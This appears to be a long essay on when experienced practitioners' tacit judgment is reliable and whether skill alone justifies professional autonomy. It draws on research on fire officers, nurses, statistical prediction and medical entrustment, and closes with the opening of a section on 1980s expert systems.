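In a later review, *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2017), Mamede and Norman concluded that general advice to slow down or beware of bias has little effect, that exercises which make doctors use and reorganise what they know have small but consistent benefits, and that many errors come from gaps in knowledge. Reflection can't fill such a gap. If the night nurse has never learned that a patient who is bleeding internally may at first have normal readings, she could list the evidence for and against every cause she can think of and still not consider internal bleeding.

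## When experienced judgment is reliable

A practitioner can be fluent, or reflect carefully, and still be wrong. P3 is a claim about results: in cases that rules do not settle, experienced practitioners are more reliable than both the rules and less experienced overseers. Psychologists have collected evidence on this since the 1950s. Those who studied experts at work were mostly impressed, unlike most of those who compared experts' predictions with a formula's.

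### Fire commanders and neonatal nurses

In *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) studied how people decide when they have only seconds to do it. They interviewed 26 fire officers, who had 23 years' experience on average, about 32 difficult incidents. Each officer told his story from beginning to end, and the interviewers then went back over it to find moments when he could have acted differently. They found 156 such moments across the incidents. The officers had compared two or more options at fewer than 12 per cent of them. At over 80 per cent, they had recognised a familiar type of situation and done what such situations normally call for. They rarely felt that they had made a decision, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest the alternatives.

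Klein called this a *recognition-primed decision*. The commander recognises what kind of fire he is facing, and one course of action comes to mind. He imagines carrying it out. If he foresees a problem, he adjusts the plan, and if he can't fix the problem, he moves on to the next most plausible plan. The Dreyfus expert responds in much the same way, except that Klein's commander usually imagines the action first.

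A fire officer led his men into a burning house and sprayed water on what looked like the centre of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than he expected. He pulled back and tried again, and noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire was in the basement beneath them. He put his decision down to a "sixth sense". The researchers' explanation is that heat, noise and the effect of water normally go together, and he reacted when they didn't.

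This is impressive, but the study wasn't designed to test P3. Klein and colleagues studied how the officers made decisions, not whether the decisions were correct, and they found errors of judgment in some of the incidents. An officer who had ordered his men out of a house that didn't collapse might not have thought the incident worth reporting.

The nurses who noticed infections in premature babies before the blood tests came back positive are a better case, because the tests provide a check on their judgment. Kahneman and Klein add in their 2009 paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, that a few of the signs the nurses used are the opposite of those in adults. An adult with an infection usually runs a fever, whereas a premature baby may turn cold.

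*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills* (Miletello, 1995) describes a similar problem with a bowel infection that kills 20 to 40 per cent of the babies who get it. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. The nurse has to notice signs that mean little separately but suggest trouble together, such as a slightly swollen belly in a baby who is also leaving more milk undigested. A protocol that compares each sign with its own threshold would miss the combination.

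Beth Crandall, who had studied these nurses with Karen Getchell-Reiter, worked with another colleague to confirm the signs of infection at a second hospital and write a training programme for new staff. *Using the Delphi technique and critical decisions method* (2026) describes a similar approach, in which interviews about recognising sepsis supplied scenarios for training student nurses. If such programmes succeed, they would weaken the case for leaving decisions to veterans, because beginners who know the signs need a veteran less. Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's interviews covered particular incidents, so they can't show how often the same nurses suspected an infection in a healthy baby.

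### Meehl and the formulas

In 1954 the American clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published a review of about 20 studies that compared predictions by human judges, mostly clinical psychologists, with predictions from simple statistical formulas. The predictions were about such things as how well students would do at college, or which patients would become violent. According to Kahneman and Klein, the formulas were more accurate in almost every study, even though they used only part of the information the clinicians had.

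Meehl thought that clinicians went wrong partly because they neglected *base rates*, meaning how common an outcome is overall. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 surgical patients deteriorate on a given night. Sixteen of those 20 become unusually quiet, but so do 98 of the other 980. So only 16 of the 114 quiet patients, or 14 per cent, are deteriorating. A nurse who considers only how often deteriorating patients go quiet would guess a much higher figure.

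*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) brought together 136 comparisons between clinicians' judgments and formulas, most of them from medicine and clinical psychology. The tasks included diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts. The formulas did better in 63 comparisons, the clinicians in 8, and 65 showed no real difference. On average the formulas were about 10 per cent more accurate.

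In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl summarize these studies as showing that the formula is almost invariably equal or superior. That is accurate, though nearly half the results were ties. Ties don't support P3 either, because P3 requires the practitioner to be *more* reliable than the formula.

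But statisticians usually fitted the formulas in these studies to the records of many past patients, whereas a committee may have chosen a ward protocol's thresholds because they seemed sensible. The night nurse's judgment could therefore be better than her protocol but worse than a good formula.

A nurse could also supply some of the information that a formula uses. Kuncel (2013) reports that people are good at collecting information but less good at combining it into a decision. A hospital might have the nurse score how worried she is about a patient from 0 to 10, then use the formula to weight that score alongside the patient's pulse.

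### The lens model

How can a formula with less information predict better? Psychologists have a way of taking a person's accuracy apart to see, called the lens model, which grew out of the work of Egon Brunswik. Suppose the nurse rates 200 patients for how badly she expects them to do, and the hospital records how badly they actually do. A statistician then fits two linear models, which are weighted sums of the same cues, such as pulse, temperature and quietness. One model predicts the outcomes and the other predicts the nurse's ratings. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, give the equation that connects them:

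r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1 − R_e²)·√(1 − R_s²)

Each letter stands for a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relationship.

- r_a, or *achievement*, is the correlation between her ratings and the outcomes. It measures how accurate she is.
- R_e is the correlation between the outcomes and the model of the outcomes. It measures how predictable the patients are from these cues.
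- R_s is the correlation between her ratings and the model of her ratings. It measures how consistently she applies her usual weights.
- G is the correlation between the two models' predictions. It is high if she gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
- C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It is positive if the patients she rates as worse than her usual weights imply also tend to do worse than the cues predict.

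If R_e = 0.8, R_s = 0.7 and G = 0.9, she weighs the cues well but not very consistently. If C is also 0, her achievement is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. A linear model of her own ratings has her weights, including her mistakes, but applies them the same way every time. Replacing her with the model therefore raises R_s to 1 and achievement to 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

To catch up, she needs another 0.22 from the second half of the equation. There, √(1 − 0.8²) is 0.6 and √(1 − 0.7²) is about 0.71, which multiply to about 0.43. So C must be more than about 0.5 for her to do better, which means she must usually have a good reason when she departs from her usual weights. The model of the outcomes would score 0.8, and she would need a C of about 0.7 to beat it.

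In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) gave 29 clinicians the results of a personality test with 11 scales and asked them to judge whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. The patients' hospital diagnoses were already on record. Goldberg fitted a linear model to each clinician's judgments and compared clinician and model on new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they came from. The clinicians picked up some real patterns that the models missed, but their inconsistency reduced their accuracy more than those patterns improved it.

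The test was rather hard on them, because a clinician who sees only 11 numbers can't notice that a patient is drunk.

Karelaia and Hogarth collected results from 259 judgment tasks, covering about 320,000 judgments. People's average achievement was 0.55, while linear models of the same people would have averaged 0.64. C averaged only 0.05 overall, with an average of 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices. If the nurse in the example had a C of 0.17, her score would rise from 0.50 to about 0.58, well short of her model's 0.72.

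These averages probably understate what practitioners can do at the bedside. The researchers assumed C was 0 where an experiment didn't report it. C was also higher when people had to find or assess the cues themselves (0.13) than when an experimenter gave them the values (0.03). In tasks with more than three cues, people who had to find the cues achieved 0.62, and those who were given them achieved 0.46. The nurse is closer to the people who had to find the cues, because she has to find her own.

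The same data support the second half of P3, the comparison with less experienced people, less well. Experts applied their weights more consistently than novices once the researchers allowed for differences between the tasks, but they were no more accurate overall. However, most of the tasks were laboratory exercises, and the average one had only 19 participants. This evidence is too limited to show that a doctor a year out of medical school can assess a surgical patient as well as a nurse with fifteen years on the ward.

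### Broken legs

Meehl himself gave a good argument for the experts. If a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the prediction. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but this one will keep him at home. Similarly, the night nurse might discover that her patient has been taking blood-thinning tablets from home on top of the ones the ward gives him, which no early warning score takes into account.

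So experts should sometimes override a formula, but whether this improves accuracy depends on how well they choose the cases. Suppose a formula correctly predicts whether a patient will deteriorate in 80 cases out of 100. One nurse overrides it in 10 cases and is right in 7, which brings the total to 84. Another overrides it in 30 cases and is right in 12. She corrects more of the formula's mistakes than the first nurse, but she also replaces 18 correct predictions with wrong ones, so the total falls to 74.

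Clinicians seem to behave more like the second nurse. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that when clinicians are free to override a formula, they see too many exceptions and make more wrong corrections than right ones. Meehl's original comparisons suggest the same. The clinicians had extra information that would have let them see a broken leg, but they still predicted less accurately than the formulas. However, they were mostly making their own predictions, which isn't quite the same as correcting a formula's.

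Counting right and wrong answers also treats every mistake as equally bad. But if the nurse rings needlessly, the doctor loses some sleep, whereas if she fails to ring in an emergency, the man may die. Suppose the hospital considers a missed emergency 20 times as bad as a needless call. Ringing is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 21, or about 5 per cent, so she could be right to make extra calls even if most of them were false alarms. This supports letting her add calls to those the protocol requires, but gives her no reason to cancel any.

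Kahneman and Klein agree that people should supervise formulas, but they note that operators become more passive and less vigilant when an automatic system is doing the work. A supervisor may therefore have stopped looking for the exceptional facts, such as a broken leg, that make a formula's prediction wrong.

### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

Klein had spent much of his career encouraging executives to use expert intuition, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his showing that intuition goes wrong. They expected to disagree when they compared their views, but they mostly agreed. Both accepted the view of Herbert Simon, Gobet's collaborator, that skilled intuition is simply recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of what she already knows. It follows that two conditions must hold before anyone can have skilled intuition.

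The environment must be regular, meaning that there are stable connections between things a person could notice, even if she couldn't name them, and what happens next. A building that is about to collapse probably gives some warning, and so does a baby with an infection. A share price gives the public no warning of its next move, because buyers and sellers would already have acted on any useful information available. A regular environment can still involve chance. Poker players lose plenty of hands they played correctly, but better play wins more money over time.

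The professional must also have had an adequate chance to learn the connections between cues and outcomes, through long practice with quick and clear feedback. Misleading feedback is worse than none. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. He felt their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he spread the disease himself and his predictions usually came true.

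| Task | Is the environment regular? | Is the feedback quick and clear? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chess move | Yes | Yes |
| Judging whether a burning building will collapse | Mostly | Yes, if it is left to burn |
| Noticing infection in a newborn | Mostly | Yes, once tests come back |
| Deciding whether to grant bail | Partly | Only for defendants who are released |
| Deciding whether a child is safe at home | Partly | Slow, and often missing |
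| Picking shares | Hardly at all | Quick, but mostly luck |
| Forecasting politics ten years ahead | Hardly at all | Very slow |

The entries for bail and child protection apply the two conditions to cases that Kahneman and Klein don't discuss. A judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether he would have come back for his trial. If a social worker takes a child into care, she can't find out what would have happened at home. The night nurse has a milder version of the same problem. If she calls the doctor and the man recovers after treatment, she can't be sure that he was ever in danger.

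Results from particular professions fit this fairly well. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed studies of experts and found that livestock judges, test pilots, accountants and grain inspectors were among those who performed well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, personnel selectors and court judges performed poorly. The political scientist Philip Tetlock later found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers.

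Court judges are, perhaps surprisingly, on the list of professions with unreliable expert judgment, though they have far more discretion than nurses. But only some of their work consists of predictions that an outcome could prove wrong. When a judge decides whether a child's pedal car counts as a vehicle, no later outcome can show whether she was right, and it isn't obvious what "more reliable" would mean.

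Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both of Shanteau's lists because they do some tasks well and others badly. Auditors, for instance, are better with hard figures such as unpaid invoices than with signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this *fractionated expertise* and think it is normal.

One of the incidents in Klein's fire study was a blaze at an oil pumping station that took nearly a week to contain and was unlike anything the local firefighters had dealt with before. Officers there recognised a familiar type of situation at only 10 of 22 decision points, compared with 117 of 134 at the other incidents. They knew they were out of their depth and eventually called in consultants.

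The two conditions explain when a person can acquire skill, but they don't guarantee that she will do better than a formula. Kahneman and Klein think that formulas do much better than people in two kinds of environment. In very irregular ones, the cues are so weak that people either miss them or use them inconsistently. In extremely regular ones, such as running an airport shuttle train, people occasionally lose concentration and make mistakes that an automated system would avoid. P3 is most plausible somewhere between the two, and in work for which no good formula exists. Many kinds of work have no good formula, because a statistician can build one only with a measurable outcome, many similar cases and conditions that won't soon change.

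In the experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth collected, people's judgment improved when they were told how the cues were related to the outcomes, but not reliably when they were told only the outcomes. A hospital that wants its nurses to learn from experience may therefore need to show them, for example, how often unusual quietness came before a collapse, as well as tell them who was moved to intensive care overnight.

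### Disagreement and confidence

Even without a formula for comparison, a hospital can learn how much its experts disagree by giving several of them the same case. Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted variation between such judgments noise. Their 2021 book *Noise* describes an insurance company that had its underwriters price the same cases independently. Executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10 per cent, but the typical difference was 55 per cent.

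Disagreement puts a lower limit on error. Suppose two experienced nurses assess the same patients, and in 30 per cent of cases one would ring the doctor and the other wouldn't. If each case has a right answer, one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates must average at least 15 per cent. They may also both be wrong in other cases, so agreement alone wouldn't prove that they were reliable. One person can also disagree with herself, as Goldberg's clinicians in effect did. Kahneman and Klein say that people who see the same information on two occasions often reach different conclusions.

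Experts can't always tell which of their intuitions to trust. Kahneman discovered this as a young man in the Israeli army, when he interviewed candidates for officer training. He left each interview feeling strongly that he knew the man and could predict how he would do. Reports from the training school showed that his predictions were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He named this feeling the *illusion of validity*.

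People feel sure when their evidence fits together, whether or not the evidence is good. The night nurse's patient is quiet, pale and slow to answer. Tiredness might cause all three, in which case she has little more evidence of trouble than if she had noticed only one, even though they look like three separate signs. An unskilled hunch feels the same as a skilled one, and people usually cannot tell where either came from.

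Some professionals seem to know their limits. Klein found that weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to give opinions outside their own area, and he and Kahneman link this to clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. That makes their caution more credible, but an employer still has to know about the feedback before relying on that caution. The nurse's certainty at three in the morning gives her a reason to ring, but it is weak evidence to anyone else that she is usually right.

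P3 therefore has to be judged one task at a time. The nurse probably notices a deteriorating patient more reliably than four thresholds do, since such patients often give some warning and she has seen many of them. She may well be better at it than a newly qualified doctor, though the evidence for that is thinner. A formula that included her worry score might do better still. Her fifteen years of experience would be a much weaker reason to prefer her guess to a formula's if she were predicting how many days the man would stay in hospital.

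## Whether skill alone earns autonomy

A hospital could accept that its night nurse notices deteriorating patients better than anyone else on duty and still ask why she should make the decision. To justify giving it to her, the argument from tacit expertise relies on P4, the premise that others should leave a decision to whoever has the more reliable judgment about it. Examples of highly skilled people in other kinds of work give reason to doubt P4.

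### The cook and the violinist

Suppose a rich family employs a master cook. He can tell from the sound of the pan when to turn the fish, though he couldn't explain it to a beginner, and the family leaves the cooking to him. But they decide what to eat. If they order chicken on a day when the turbot is much better, he may say so, but he still cooks the chicken. After thirty years he may even predict better than they can which dish they would enjoy. Under P4 he should then overrule them and serve the turbot, which is absurd, because they are entitled to choose their own dinner.

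An orchestral violinist may likewise have a better sense than the conductor of how fast a slow movement should go. She still plays at his tempo, because interpreting the piece is his job and because it matters more that the orchestra plays at one tempo than that the tempo is the best one.

A defender of P4 could restrict it to the means of reaching an aim that someone else has set. This version is more plausible, and it explains why nobody tells the cook when to turn the fish. But it justifies no more discretion for a surgeon than for the cook. In *The Professional-Client Relationship*, Michael Bayles (1981) gives the example of a car mechanic whom customers trust to know whether an oil filter needs changing. The mechanic has discretion over the filter but not over where the customer drives. If doctors and lawyers deserve more discretion than the mechanic, something besides skill must justify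 it.

### Judgment about ends

A cook is told what to make, but a doctor often has to work out what the treatment should achieve. A patient who complains of dizziness may need a cure, some relief or only reassurance. Minnesota State's *The fiduciary relationship*, a textbook chapter on professional ethics, distinguishes a client's needs from his wishes. According to the chapter, the professional is responsible for assessing those needs because the client may misunderstand his own situation.

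The medical ethicist Robert Veatch (1972), in *Models for Ethical Medicine in a Revolutionary Age*, argued that doctors can't avoid value judgments. Even a doctor who tried to present only the facts would have to choose which facts were significant. If he managed to exclude values, Veatch thought, he would be no better than a plumber who unblocks pipes without asking questions.

But professionals who make judgments about ends aren't necessarily good at it. Veatch imagines a doctor telling a pregnant woman who has taken thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, that, speaking as a physician, this is a risk she shouldn't take. He knows from his training the odds of a healthy baby, but not whether she should accept them. Veatch calls this mistake the "generalization of expertise". Bayles adds that professionals have no training in value choices and may not know a client's values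 well enough to choose for him. A lawyer can tell a divorcing man that he needn't agree to such large child support payments, but the man may want to make them for his children's sake.

The need for judgment about ends therefore counts against P4 more than for it. The evidence that experienced practitioners are reliable concerns things like infections and fires, and gives no reason to think that a doctor knows better than her patient what matters in his life. She does need to recognise when a technical question has become a question about values, so that she can leave the decision to him.

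### A duty that can oppose instructions

Minnesota State contrasts professionals with people who sell cars or look after lawns. A car dealer may know his products thoroughly and ask good questions about what a customer needs, but he has no duty to put the customer's interests above his own. According to the chapter, roughly 90 per cent of American financial advisers also have no *fiduciary* duty, meaning a duty to act in the client's best interests. They may recommend an investment that earns them a commission even if another would suit the client much better.

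Sometimes this duty requires a professional to refuse a request. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people asked their doctors for ivermectin, a drug against parasites, and almost all the doctors refused because it had no proven benefit against the virus and could do harm. Minnesota State also describes a case based on events in Minnesota in 2019. A woman drove ten miles through a snowstorm to buy emergency contraception, and the pharmacist, who had it in stock, refused to sell it on religious grounds. A duty to the client can justify the doctors' refusal, because they were protecting their patients' health, but not the pharmacist's, because he put his own convictions in place of the aim the woman had chosen.

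Lawyers have less room to oppose a client. According to LSU Law Center's *Attorneys and Autonomy*, a lawyer should argue for what her client wants even if it is bad for him, as long as she doesn't help him commit a crime. For example, she might defend a mentally ill homeless man's right to freeze under a bridge. A summary of American law that UMKC School of Law uses in teaching says she should pursue the client's lawful objectives "as defined by the client after consultation". Here she is more like the cook than a doctor is. But she can usually decline a case. Abraham Lincoln reportedly told a man he could win him $600 from a widow with six children, and refused to take the case.

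Loyalty matters because clients can seldom check the work. A patient under anaesthetic can't tell whether the surgeon is removing his gallbladder because it is diseased or because she is paid per operation. Greater skill doesn't reduce the risk of such deception and may make it harder to detect.

### Answerability and knowing one's limits

A person is answerable if others can ask her for reasons, hold her to them and make her bear the consequences. The cook answers to the family, who can dismiss him for serving dull food. A doctor also answers to courts, licensing bodies and colleagues, who judge her by medical standards as well as by whether the patient was pleased. Being answerable gives her a reason to be careful and gives other people a way to correct her, though it doesn't make her judgment accurate.

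Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse an order to step off the kerb in front of a car. Such a dog has the skill to protect its owner and a sort of latitude to disobey. But it has nothing like professional standing, because it can't give its reasons or be held to them, and a person has to answer for what it does.

Professionals also need to know where their skill ends. Minnesota State counts staying within one's expertise among a professional's duties. This is harder when the skill is tacit, because a practitioner can't check whether her rules cover a new case, and her confidence is a poor guide. A cook making her first soufflé soon finds out whether she has the skill, but a doctor who strays outside her field may not find out for years.

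### Who decides what

Bayles thought the central question about professionals and clients was who makes which decisions, and he compared several models of the relationship. In one of his examples, a doctor advises bed rest for a patient who is about to complete a business deal that will earn her a promotion. The models give the doctor very different amounts of discretion.

| Model | What happens to the patient | What the doctor may decide |
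|---|---|---|
| Agency | She asks for something to keep her on her feet, and he supplies it | How to carry out her instructions |
| Contract | They bargain as equals over what he will do | Whatever their agreement leaves to him |
| Paternalist | He decides she must rest, and may exaggerate the danger to make her agree | Both the aim and the treatment |
| Fiduciary | He explains the options and recommends rest, but she chooses to work | What to propose, and technical matters such as the dose |

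Bayles rejected the agency model because professionals have obligations to people other than their clients and are expected to judge independently, unlike a soldier, who has to do things the army's way. An auditor who took directions from the company she was auditing would be useless. The contract model assumes that the parties are equals, but a client usually knows less, has more at stake and may be too ill to shop around. The model fits better when a company hires consulting engineers.

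Bayles also considered the legal scholar Charles Fried's suggestion that a lawyer is a kind of limited friend. But the concern goes only from lawyer to client, and the client pays for it. Bayles quoted a critic who said Fried had described "the classical notion, not of friendship, but of prostitution".

P4 most directly supports the paternalist model, whose main argument is that the professional knows better what is good for the client. Bayles replies that much of what professionals know doesn't bear on the client's choice. A patient choosing between two drugs doesn't need to know how her disease works, but she does need to know that one of them will make her less alert. He also cites Douglas Rosenthal's 1974 study of personal injury claims, which compared the money clients received with an expert panel's valuation of their cases. The less the clients had taken part, the further their awards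 fell short of the valuation. Active clients may have differed in other ways, such as picking better lawyers, so the study doesn't prove that taking part raised the awards, but it gives no support for leaving everything to the lawyer.

Bayles preferred the fiduciary model, in which the professional proposes and the client consents. The professional needn't ask for consent on matters that are mainly technical or have little effect on the client's values, such as a drug dose or a short postponement of a hearing. Veatch defended a similar model, which he called a contract, in which the patient's values set the framework and the doctor makes many small decisions within it.

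Ben Davies writes on Oxford's *Practical Ethics* blog that a person can let someone else make even very important decisions and keep the authority to take them back. He compares this to the view that voters lend decisions to members of parliament. A doctor isn't being paternalistic if she makes a decision after her patient says "you decide."

Real relationships mix the models. UMKC School of Law's *The Attorney-Client Relationship* traces the lawyer's position to contract, agency and fiduciary principles, and suggests that the best answer to anyone who asks about its nature is probably "why do you ask?" The fiduciary model seems the best guide to how much discretion professionals should have, but its weak point is that the professional usually decides which matters are too technical to mention. A doctor who is tired after a long clinic may leave out too much.

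### Justifying a judgment nobody can fully explain

Under the fiduciary model, professionals owe clients an explanation. But if expertise is partly tacit, experienced practitioners can't fully explain their judgments. Some psychologists have also found that people's explanations of their own judgments can be wrong as well as incomplete.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) report asking 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it, usually with a worried look.

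Nisbett's study with Nancy Bellows is more relevant to professional work. Women read a file on an applicant for a counselling job, and the researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant was attractive, whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant and then said how each detail had affected their ratings. Their reports correlated 0.94 with the real effects for her intelligence, but −0.31 for how much they liked her, 0.14 for how sympathetic they thought she would be and 0.11 for how flexible. Other people who had only heard the details described were about as accurate on each rating.

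Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their judgments often don't observe what caused those judgments. They infer a plausible cause from common beliefs about what influences people, and are right when those beliefs happen to be right. A social worker could therefore say sincerely that a bruise worried her when she was really reacting to the mother's rudeness.

Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, studied how people explained their choices in experiments where researchers secretly swapped the chosen option for another. Many people didn't notice the swap and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. The researchers found very few differences between these reasons and the ones people gave for their real choices.

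Nisbett and Wilson admitted some weaknesses. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. The shoppers may also have denied the effect of position because it sounded silly. Someone choosing between identical stockings has no good reason for the choice, unlike the neonatal nurses, who recalled real signs of infection when interviewers questioned them carefully.

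The article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics about the stocking study confuse the process of deciding with its causes. On this view, a shopper might know how she compared the stockings without knowing why the last pair appealed to her. The distinction is reasonable, but it won't satisfy a patient who wants to know whether his accent influenced his doctor, because he is asking about causes.

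Professionals can still justify their judgments to some extent by pointing to a track record, even if they can't accurately report what caused those judgments. If a nurse has usually been right when she called about a patient in trouble, the doctor has a reason to come even when the nurse can only say that the patient looks wrong. But a track record covers many cases, and a mother who has lost custody of her child wants to know about the decision in her own case. A track record also can't show that the practitioner was pursuing the client's aims.

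Justifying a decision afterwards comes closer to what the mother wants. A judge may form a view of a case long before she can defend it, but she then has to write down reasons that a higher court can test. That court asks whether the facts and the law support her ruling, however she first arrived at it. Likewise, the nurse's hunch can lead the doctor to press on the man's abdomen and find it rigid, and that finding justifies treatment whatever prompted the call. But a clever person can also find respectable reasons for a prejudiced decision.

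A reviewer can look for prejudice by comparing many decisions. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) compared people's accounts of how they had made a series of choices with a computational model of those choices. An agency could do something similar with its social workers, to see whether the factors they say matter are the ones that predict their decisions.

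Reviewing outcomes also helps, but it comes too late for the person already harmed and works badly where nobody learns what a different decision would have led to. None of these methods fully explains a tacit judgment to the client, but together they can give him good reason to accept it, provided that someone other than the practitioner does the checking.

### How medicine grants discretion

Medical schools and hospitals face the problem of P4 every day, because they have to decide when to stop watching a trainee. Many now use *entrustable professional activities*, which the Dutch education researcher Olle ten Cate introduced in 2005. *The recommended description of an entrustable professional activity* (ten Cate and Taylor, 2020) defines one as a unit of professional practice that supervisors can fully entrust to a trainee once she has shown the competence to do it unsupervised. Entrustment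 is the decision to let her do it under a stated, lower level of supervision. Each decision covers a particular task, so she may work alone on one task and need close supervision on another.

The scale has five levels. A doctor training in colonoscopy, the examination of the bowel with a flexible camera, would pass through them like this.

| Level | What the trainee may do | Colonoscopy |
|---|---|---|
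| 1 | Watch | She stands beside the consultant while he examines the patient |
| 2 | Act with a supervisor in the room | She guides the camera, and he can take over at once |
| 3 | Act with a supervisor quickly available | He works in his office and comes if she rings |
| 4 | Act unsupervised | She examines her own list of patients, with only distant oversight |
| 5 | Supervise others | She stands beside a new trainee |

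The move to level 4 needs good evidence. One rule sets the requirement at 140 supervised colonoscopies, but ten Cate and Taylor cite a study in which trainees needed 500 before all of them reached a 90 per cent success rate. Counting procedures, like counting a nurse's years of service, is therefore a poor substitute for looking at results. Ten Cate and Taylor recommend that a committee use several sources, such as direct observation, case discussions and reports from colleagues, and they warn against calculating competence from numbers alone.

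Ability isn't enough either. In *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016), ten Cate lists three other qualities that supervisors should look for: integrity, reliability and humility. Integrity means honesty and good intentions towards patients. If the trainee can't get the camera to the far end of the bowel, she has to record that rather than write that she saw nothing wrong. Reliability means working conscientiously and predictably, which differs from the accuracy in P3. She has to ask about blood-thinning drugs every time, even with the last patient on a Friday. Humility means knowing her limits and asking for help, for example by ringing the consultant as soon as she suspects she has torn the bowel wall. Supervisors can explore this in advance by asking, "What will you do when you don't know what to do?" Ten Cate and Taylor add agency, a readiness to act on problems outside one's strict duties,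 such as a patient in the next bay who is struggling to breathe.

A supervisor who tells a trainee to see tonight's patients alone makes what ten Cate calls an *ad hoc* decision, which depends on the case and on who is nearby. A *summative* decision is lasting. It recognises the trainee's ability and gives her both permission and a duty to act unsupervised, so she can't leave the work to others when it is inconvenient.

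Ten Cate and Taylor recommend setting an expiry date on even a summative decision, because a doctor's skills decay if they stop practising the task. They also give the example of a trainee whom a general hospital trusts to manage complicated births unsupervised. If she moves to a specialist centre that takes only highly complex cases, she may need to go back to level 2 or 3 for a while, because she acquired her skill with different patients.

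These practices conflict with P4 in a way that the cook doesn't. Suppose the trainee now completes 90 per cent of her colonoscopies and the consultant completes 98 per cent. Under P4, he should do all the colonoscopies. The hospital lets her work alone because she is good enough, he doesn't have time for every patient, and future patients will need doctors who have learned to work without him. So a practitioner can deserve discretion even if their judgment isn't the most reliable available.

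Ten Cate and Taylor offer guidance but don't prove that patients do better under the scheme, and supervisors don't always follow it. They note that supervisors tend to promote a struggling trainee by default when there is little evidence against her.

### Which conditions are necessary

P4 fails in both directions, since the cook has superior judgment but no right to choose the dinner, and the trainee has the right to work alone but inferior judgment. A better premise would make a professional's discretion depend on several conditions:

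- **Skill.** She is reliable enough at this task, considering what a mistake would cost and how easily someone could put it right.
- **Loyalty.** She uses her skill for the client, even against his instructions if her role requires it, and within what she owes to other people.
- **Respect for the client's ends.** She notices when a decision turns on his values and leaves it to him.
- **Answerability.** Others can ask her for reasons, test them and make her bear the consequences.
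- **Knowledge of her limits.** She can tell when a case is beyond her, and gets help.
- **Authorisation.** Someone entitled to grant the discretion has granted it, for this task and in this setting.

A practitioner needn't meet all six conditions herself to exercise discretion under close supervision. A consultant in the room can notice when a trainee is out of her depth, and he can answer for what she does. All six do seem necessary for professional autonomy, because nobody is standing by to make up for what she lacks. This is a claim about who ought to have autonomy, since many people have had it without humility.

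No combination of personal qualities is enough to earn autonomy, since a retired surgeon may keep them all and still not be allowed to operate. Those who grant authority can also have good reasons to withhold it from someone who meets every other condition. For example, two excellent judges may give different sentences for the same crime, so a legislature may prefer a fixed scale that treats offenders alike, even if it suits some less well. Personal qualities are a strong reason to grant discretion, but other reasons can outweigh them.

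A night nurse with fifteen years' experience has a good case for being allowed to ring the doctor when she thinks a patient is in trouble. She is probably skilled enough at spotting trouble, the ward manager can question her in the morning, and the decision about treatment passes to the doctor, who is trained to make it. Her experience wouldn't justify letting her change the patient's drugs. And if he is awake and clear-headed and says he doesn't want anyone to examine him, the decision is his, however good her judgment is.

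## Whether neural networks have tacit expertise

Hubert Dreyfus spent much of his career arguing that computers could not match a professional's skill. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he said that programs work by following rules, whereas human experts rely on know-how that rules cannot capture. For about twenty years, developments in artificial intelligence seemed to support his view.

### Rules taken from experts

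In the 1980s many companies invested in expert systems, programs that applied "if–then" rules taken from human specialists. An engineer would interview a specialist, write down how she said she made her decisions, and turn her answers into code. If he had interviewed the night nurse, she might have told him that an unusually quiet patient needs a doctor. The program would then have raised alarms for many patients who didn't need one. She would have explained that of course she didn't mean patients who had just had morphine. He would have added that exception, and she would soon have thought of another.

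Edward Feigenbaum, who pioneered expert systems, described how specialists would state a rule and then say that anyone who had seen enough patients knew it wasn't really true. The Dreyfus brothers thought this happened because any expert regresses when she calculates. When asked for rules, she falls back on the ones she learned as a beginner, so a program built on them performs at a beginner's level or not far above it.

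Some expert systems did better than that. Mycin, a Stanford program with about 500 rules, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. In a 1979 test, eight specialists judged its prescriptions for ten patients with meningitis acceptable 65 per cent of the time, compared with 62.5 per cent for the best Stanford doctor. But somebody had to examine the patient and type in the findings, and the program was useless outside its narrow subject. Expert systems were also expensive to keep up to date, and enthusiasm for them had faded by the early 1990s.

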